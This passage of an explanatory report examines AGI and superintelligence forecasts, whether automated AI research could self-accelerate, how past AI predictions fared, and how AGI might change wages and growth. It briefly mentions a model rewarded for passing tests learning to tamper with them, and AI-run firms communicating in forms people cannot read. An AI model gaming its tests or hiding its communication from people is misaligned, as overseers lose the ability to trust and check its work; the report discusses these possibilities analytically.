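Effective compute grows through both additional training compute and better software. Suppose software normally supplies a share s of that growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace and software progress becomes m times as fast, effective compute grows (1 − s) + sm times as fast. For its growth rate to double, m must be 1 + 1/s. Software progress must therefore be 3 times as fast if software supplies half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra uses this range of shares, which is reasonable. Under the growth rates in the DeepMind report,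 software's share is about 45% if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and about 58% if they become six times as efficient.

Software progress in turn depends on research labour, L, and compute for experiments, C. Cotra treats them as about equally important, which in a standard economic formula (called Cobb–Douglas) makes the pace of software progress proportional to

√(L × C).

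If C stays on its past trend, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast requires 6 to 9 times as much labour as there would otherwise have been. Cotra widens this range to 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimates.

The easiest improvements then run out sooner, so each new one takes more work. Growth in the human workforce used to make up for this, but hiring has not accelerated as fast as progress has, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, while calling it very uncertain. This would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually add less, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

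The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Required speed-up of labour |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles; labour and experiment compute matter equally | 6 to 9 |
| AI makes progress only 1.7 times as fast | 4 to 6 |
| AI makes progress only 1.4 times as fast | about 3 |
| Progress doubles; labour matters twice as much as compute | 4 to 5 |
| Progress doubles; labour matters half as much as compute | 16 to 27 |

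All the rows assume that software supplies between half and two thirds of normal progress, and they leave out the extra allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They also assume that Anthropic's index rises in proportion to the number of doublings of effective compute. If models recently became better at benchmarks for some other reason, the calculation overstates how much faster the researchers are.

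Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That is close to 10, but the figure comes from informal emoji polls. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging its effect on their speed.

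Evidence from code output gives a lower number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. This evidence is as consistent with a 3- or 4-fold speed-up as with a 10-fold one.

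### Is AI research as easy to check as mathematics?

AI improved very quickly at mathematics because computers can check the results, and Patel thinks the same will soon happen in AI research. The main reason, as in Patel's reply to Ord, is that developers can test whether a change makes a model better. A developer would welcome a thousand small improvements to its training recipe even if nobody understood them, whereas a thousand proofs of minor conjectures might teach mathematicians little.

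Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already noticed that attention, its main component, could carry information across long passages and let computers do more of the training in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If important advances often consist of combining known ideas, models with vast knowledge that can keep searching indefinitely should be good at finding such combinations.

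Some direct evidence suggests that models can do parts of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The test does not cover deciding which new results to look for, which is harder than reproducing known ones.

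*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel largely accepts the complaint, agreeing that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace Patel's video editor. But Patel argues that AI only has to become very good at AI research, because that research would then make it better at everything else. Patel expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

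Cindy Wu raised the harder objection that someone has to define a measure before AI can improve results on it. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game, and in finding training data.

Patel replies that good measures of general progress already exist, such as a model's loss on unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model that knew only what people had written by 1700 could work out general relativity. On data, Patel points to the study with Jerry Han, which found that training text had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else.

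These answers are good for pre-training but weaker for the reinforcement learning that follows, which the study with Han did not cover. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, so an AI researcher that only tried to lower the loss would have missed most of the improvement between them. Models were also still bad at designing evaluations when METR tested them, and that skill is close to the one Wu had in mind.

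Patel's last point is that learning methods carry over from one field to another. Researchers built the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models are now useful for much more. Both examples support Patel, but people still had to provide data and training tasks for the new fields.

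Cunningham and colleagues allow that this transfer may fail. Their model separates "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. A loop could be strong for narrow capabilities and weak for broad ones. METR's estimate can't show whether this is happening, because it concerns well-specified tasks. If the gains are mostly narrow, Anthropic might build far better programmers and mathematicians without getting much closer to an AI that could run a sales department.

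Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, expects something like this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train across many chips. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the resulting models very different in nature.

### Will experiments or a shortage of ideas slow it down?

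AI systems that do research can think faster than people, but they still have to wait for experiments. Suppose 70% of a project is thinking and programming, and 30% is waiting for training runs that nobody can speed up. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project would still take 30% as long as before, so it would go only 3.3 times as fast. In Cotra's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute, so there is no such ceiling.

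In the strongest version of this objection, extra labour makes almost no difference unless compute grows faster too. Davidson thinks METR's result rules that out, since Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in compute. Davidson considers the most plausible version to be that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Programming often held researchers up when an idea took two days to program, but if it takes ten minutes, they will soon have more ideas waiting than their chips can test. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might also never discover algorithms that help only in very large training runs.

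AI could relieve some of this pressure by choosing its experiments better, since running many poorly chosen ones uses a lot of compute. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable systems might need fewer experiments because they start from better hypotheses. Research judgement matters most when choosing experiments, but there is also the least evidence of progress in this area.

The other worry is that ideas get harder to find. The r model already includes this, since a lower r means that each improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson sees some evidence that r is higher than expected, because part of the recent acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater effort. That evidence is weak because researchers find the easy improvements first when they open up a new method, so progress may look fast until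 those run out.

METR's assessment strongly persuaded Davidson that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately that an explosion will follow. This difference seems justified. The assessment is direct evidence that AI already helps a great deal with research. But whether the loop can sustain itself depends on what happens once AI does nearly all the research, and no company has reached that point. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

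### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one would help with the others.

The simplest route to superintelligence is to keep scaling. A developer with AGI and enough money, chips, energy and data could run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that the result would not be superintelligence, even if each copy stayed at human level. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, but a model can also use extra computing power to improve its answers and then learn from the better versions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess this way, although it had the advantage that the rules of chess determine who has won.

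Scaling would also fail if current kinds of neural networks can't reach AGI or go far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues call one possible obstacle the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, so they pick up concepts people have already formed and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations, as scientists have had to do. A model with this weakness could become excellent at applying the physics concept of a field but would never have invented it.

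Developers would then need the second route, a new method, perhaps agents that learn mostly by interacting with the world or hardware that works more like a brain. This route is the hardest to forecast because nobody can extrapolate from methods that don't exist yet. AI research may also get harder as the field matures, though models well short of AGI could help with that research.

A third possibility is that many AGIs form an organisation that can do far more than any of its members. Human organisations need layers of managers because people can exchange only so much information. An AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and the employees could all be copies of it. But human groups benefit when their members know different things. Today's AI "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, so a thousand of them may all miss the same things. One persuasive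 agent with a wrong idea might also convince all the others.

On the fourth route, recursive self-improvement, AI can pass on better code to its successors, as well as data such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions. Groups of agents can also divide up their work more efficiently and use the resources they save to make further improvements. Genewein and colleagues compare these three processes with genetic evolution, cultural evolution and the division of labour in human history, respectively.

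All three kinds of improvement require a way to tell whether the new system is really better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and it is the general form of Wu's objection. Developers would need detailed, reliable scores for general intelligence at levels above their own, and would have to produce them as fast as the AI improved. AI can help write and mark the tests, but a flaw in its judgement could then pass into the next generation. Making better chips would also cause delay, since factories can't speed up as much as software can.

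Governments or developers could also deliberately slow any of the four routes, perhaps after an accident or because of public opposition. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a slowdown would last without international coordination, because companies and countries would fear falling behind. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work. METR had arrived at Anthropic a month earlier to find out how much the company was speeding up.

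## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good are their forecasts?

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that range comes from different definitions and methods, and some from disagreement about whether AI research will keep speeding up. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against an agreed arrival date, but many smaller predictions about AI have already come true or failed.

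### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys are of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023, these researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. But their 50% date for when every occupation could be fully automated was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2047 and 2116 dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey a year before.

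The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations makes little sense because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks. Respondents may have imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as priest, or they may not have thought about the question carefully.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the survey responses. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, although neither researcher thinks the chance is close to even. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the question differently can move the answer by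 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

Researchers' predicted dates have not always moved closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before the rapid rise of large language models. A newer survey wave from December 2024 had over 1,000 respondents, but it also predates most of the progress in mathematics and programming.

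### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, along with 60 superforecasters. Under LEAP's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

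Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and even odds only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. The dates are also for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company builds it.

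The institute itself once misreported the answers to a question of this kind. *Introducing LEAP* gave experts' chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030. An expected share can be very different from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote might give that candidate only a 5% chance of winning. The institute corrected the mistake after readers noticed it.

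### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. In February 2026 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, but in 2020 the median was 50 years away.

One of the four conditions in the Metaculus definition requires general robotic abilities, which could delay the date until well after AI can do most office work. But the definition doesn't require AI to complete long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Different definitions probably explain part of the 17-year gap between Metaculus and the LEAP experts. Differences between the forecasters may explain another part, since people who choose to forecast AGI on a website tend to be unusually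 interested in AI.

### Compute models and trend lines

A compute-based forecast depends on how much effective compute AGI requires and how quickly effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, a system that needs a million times today's level is six years away. Forecasters have data on the growth rate, but they have to guess how much compute AGI requires.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, originally based its guess on METR's time horizons. Its model predicts when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of that date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he cut the 80%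 time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

The forecast date depends heavily on these choices. In April 2026 the best 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 10.4 more doublings. That is about three and a half years at 4 months per doubling, and almost five at 5.5 months. Requiring three working years instead of one adds another six to nine months. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than any of these because his model allows the doubling time to shrink.

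In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Their November forecast came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

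Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is reasonable if the model is sound. But the model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up this large, which suggests that the model is flawed. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

Forecasters can also extrapolate trends without modeling compute. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Even 97% would not amount to AGI, because the study counts work of "minimally sufficient" quality as a success and covers only tasks that a language model could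 attempt.

### AI 2027 and other written scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company automates its own programming early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. To write a scenario like this, forecasters have to work out how one event would lead to another, and readers can check the intermediate steps.

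But it does not give a probability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that 2027 was the authors' most likely date rather than their median. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still expect AGI to arrive later, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Date or probability |
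|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AI meets four conditions, including robotics | 50% by 2033 |
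| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | AI does most text-based tasks acceptably | 88–97% success by 2030 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence | Late 2027, in the scenario |

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the late-2026 debate

Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

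They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the real world. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it can. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that this happens in 2027. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing too many examples, to disappear fairly quickly after that. They agree that 20% and 50% are not very far apart, since either would justify serious preparation. Erdil also expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

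Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has a forecast close to Kokotajlo's. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate of a roughly one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Patel, the podcast's host, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Earlier in 2026, he thought it was most of a decade away.

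In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. His most important point is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Many people who predict later dates accept that AI may soon do that research, but doubt that it would quickly produce AI that beats experts in other fields, where good data are harder to collect. METR's assessment contains no evidence on whether it would.

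Tadepalli also thinks AI contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more chips.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of enormous speed-ups. He calculates that if AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest models rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This probably understates the speed-up from AI as a whole, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it makes the staff's reports of a 12-fold speed-up hard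 to believe.

Given these objections, the forecast of automated AI research is more credible than the forecast of superintelligence. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI research will be automated in 2027, the step from there to superintelligence depends on untested assumptions about learning in other fields.

### Which forecasts have come true?

Most forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 wave, the median was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after that wave and almost three decades before its median forecast.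 An AI-assisted, computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

The LEAP experts did better in 2025 but were still too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter gave 30% or less. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires that an AI solve the problem independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question may stay open for some time. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most panellists, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

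The table compares other forecasts with what happened. The revenue figures are annualised.

| Who and what | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming tasks | 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 80% time horizon | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters, combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
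| *AI 2027*, revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*, score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| Elon Musk, AI smarter than any single human | By the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, AI writes 90% of code | In 2025 | Did not happen |
| Sam Altman, AI agents join the workforce | In 2025 | Missed, by one scorer's judgement |

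The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the verdicts on the three company leaders come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five forecasts the ledger had settled by September, only one had come true, the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the ledger deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it probably makes forecasters in general look more overconfident than they are.

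Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI's results from 2026 arguably meet that standard in mathematics, but "most disciplines" also includes biology and engineering. In November, none of the models Epoch AI tested met the standard it sets for its own employees on any task. Anthropic will probably miss the date, but unless progress stalls, its forecast will be much closer to the actual date than the researchers' forecast of 2047. Amodei's own forecast, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, has a year left before its deadline, and Altman's, AGI during Donald Trump's second term, has two.

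Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd also reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*. The team that wrote the scenario made that estimate, and also made one in November that put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story.

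Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, but that doesn't mean every forecast should move earlier. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The company leaders' clearest misses were predictions that AI would replace or surpass people in general, which is much closer to AGI than a score on a mathematics test is. Todd's comparison also covers only 18 months, during which progress sped up. Todd had expected a rate between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. In a slowdown, the most aggressive forecasters would be the least accurate.

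Some forecasts are too vague to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, whose final prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich graded last year's ten predictions, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition of AGI, it is hard to see how he will grade this one.

### Money, selection and missing feedback

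Company leaders have a reason to predict AGI soon, because it helps them raise money and recruit. They also see unreleased models before anyone else, so their forecasts shouldn't be ignored. Financial interest doesn't explain the wider disagreement very well. Erdil works for an AI developer but expects AGI much later than Kokotajlo, who left one and wants companies to slow down. LEAP compared forecasts between its groups of experts and found significant differences in only 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at the five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about the people with the most at stake.

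The choice of forecasters can matter more. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using the Metaculus definition. A year later, Samotsvety, another team with an excellent forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which accounts for some of the difference. Samotsvety also knew far more about AI, and more of its members already thought AI was important. 80,000 Hours treats this knowledge and these prior views as both a strength and a bias, and there is no way to separate the two.

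Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to learn from. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out every day whether they were right and adjust. Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting political events a few months ahead, and that skill may not transfer to a technology without precedent. A good record on short-term AI forecasts is slightly reassuring, but a person can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about which scores would amount to AGI.

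Surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find encouraging. The forecasters rely on much of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. METR's time horizons feed into the AI Futures Project's model and appear in the LEAP questionnaire. A single METR assessment, with much of its evidence redacted, was also the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Investors who expect AGI soon pay for more chips, which may bring it closer, while a government that believed Christiano's one-in-three estimate might order companies to slow down.

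## How quickly would AGI change the economy, and would wages or capital gain?

Even a company that knew when AGI would arrive would not know when its market would change, because people and organisations would first have to adopt the technology. Some researchers expect adoption to take decades however capable AI becomes. Others calculate that AGI would soon make the economy double every year.

### The case for slow diffusion

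The best-known argument for a slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The essay separates inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and wider diffusion. It argues that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

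One of their precedents is the long delay before electricity raised factory productivity. The gains came once owners had redesigned factories around production lines, which also required different hiring and training.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for reliability to slow AI down in a similar way. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took over two decades because developers had to limit each round of practice for safety. Mistakes in customer service are less dangerous but still cost money. Organisations don't write down much of what they know, so AI may have to learn some jobs separately at each firm.

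"AI as Normal Technology" gives little weight to how quickly people took up chatbots. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% used personal computers within three years. But computers were expensive, and the comparison counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position in November. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it takes effect. In one of their examples, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They think the discussion should go on to ask whether regulators and researchers could speed up the trials,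 for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. If they are right, the length of the delay depends partly on what people choose to do, and the history of electricity is only a rough guide to it.

### What has AI changed so far?

Only about a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, and that share was not growing.

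Even among programmers, who use AI heavily, finished output has grown far less than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not keep up either. Someone still has to decide what to build, make sure it works and find people who want it.

Effects on employment are even harder to find. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, said on Patel's podcast in June that "you really have to squint" to see any in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis. Jobs for junior software developers may have grown a little more slowly than before.

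All this evidence fits the case for slow diffusion, but it concerns AI that needs supervision and is less informative about AI that could do a whole job unsupervised.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Suppose ten people at a firm produce market reports. Eight write them and two check them. If AI makes the writing instant, the firm can move all ten people to checking and produce five times as many reports. It can't do better than that, however good the AI is at writing, because a fifth of the original work remains. In general, if AI makes a share a of the work instant, output rises by a factor of at most

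1/(1 − a).

The limit is a factor of 5 when AI does 80% of the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 100 when it does 99%. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first few, and years of disappointing results could come before a very large effect.

How many of the ten people keep their jobs depends on how many more reports customers want at the lower price. If they want five times as many, all ten stay. If they want only twice as many, the firm needs four checkers and can lay off the other six. Imas stresses that economists have little data on how demand would respond. People seem to want much more software as it gets cheaper, but they do not eat much more when food gets cheaper.

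People could eventually become the bottleneck. The economist Philip Trammell, another guest on Patel's podcast, pointed out that if AI does nine-tenths of a job and a person does the last tenth more slowly or less well, the person will hold back the whole product. The firm may then prefer to do without the person.

### Could AGI run new firms instead?

The usual reply to the argument about slow organisations is that AGI would not have to wait for them. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild an existing plant around electric motors, but a new firm could start with the right layout. Similarly, a firm that used AI for nearly everything from the start would have no old habits to change. Patel expects that such firms would find it hard to include people, because the AI systems would think thousands of times faster and might communicate in a form that people can't read.

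This argument is most convincing for software, where a new firm needs little more than computing power and customers. A new drug company would have to run the same trials as an old one, and a new law firm would need a licence and someone for clients to hold responsible. Trammell considers rules that reserve professions for humans temporary, but they could easily outlast a company's investment plan.

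Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, argues that even very slow diffusion would not prevent an economic explosion. In this thought experiment, AGI can do everything a person can, including physical work through robots. It starts with the equivalent of 100 million workers, and their number doubles every year. In a standard formula for the economy, output is proportional to

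K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling labour alone raises output by about 59%. Capital then grows too, and soon output itself roughly doubles every year.

Now suppose that actual output closes only about 3.4% of the gap to potential output each year, which would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output is about three times its starting level. Actual output reaches about 34 times its starting level after nine years, so a 20-year half-life for diffusion delays the boom by only about four years.

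The arithmetic is right, but it depends on potential output doubling every year. If potential output grew by 5.8% a year instead, the same process would eventually leave actual output about 17 years behind. So people who disagree about how long AGI would take to change the economy may really disagree about how fast it could make the economy grow. Annual doubling would require enormous numbers of new chips and robots, and Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

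Most economists and forecasters expect much less growth than that. Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts estimated the effect of AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They thought it would add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, compared with slow AI progress. After 25 years, the economy would be about 45% larger than under slow progress, which seems a very small gain from machines that can do most of what people do.

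### Tools or agents?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, compares two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI only helps people, mainly by making researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can also replace workers and researchers completely. The model for Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 × [A(H + ωN)]^0.65.

Y is output, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. In Tool World, N is zero.

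Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average size of economy in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few runs with explosive growth pull the averages in the last column up a lot. Agent World's economy is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's in 2045, but at the median growth rates it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

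Sytsma's forecast depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Nobody knows this number, so the report uses a thousandfold range. The model also has a threshold like the one in the market-report example. Agents add little to growth when they make up 10% to 50% of the research workforce, but a great deal when they make up more than 90%.

The size of the gap partly follows from the assumptions that agents are perfect substitutes for people, the transition has no friction, and the safety problems are solved, while Tool World always depends on how many people there are. The estimates are therefore closer to an upper bound on the benefits of agents than to a forecast, and they leave out who gets the money.

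### Restrepo's model of wages

Economists divide income into the labour share, which people earn as wages, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of things such as machines, buildings and companies. Labour's share has stayed at around 60% for a long time, despite the automation since the Industrial Revolution.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the economy after AGI and distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or moving goods, unless the price of that work rises without limit. It can grow without more "supplementary" work, possibly including hospitality, literature and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

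The argument assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Any bottleneck work done only by people would hold back everything else as computing power grew. So it eventually becomes worthwhile to use AI for all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too.

If all work is bottleneck work and there is only one kind of worker, output becomes

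Y = A(Q + cH).

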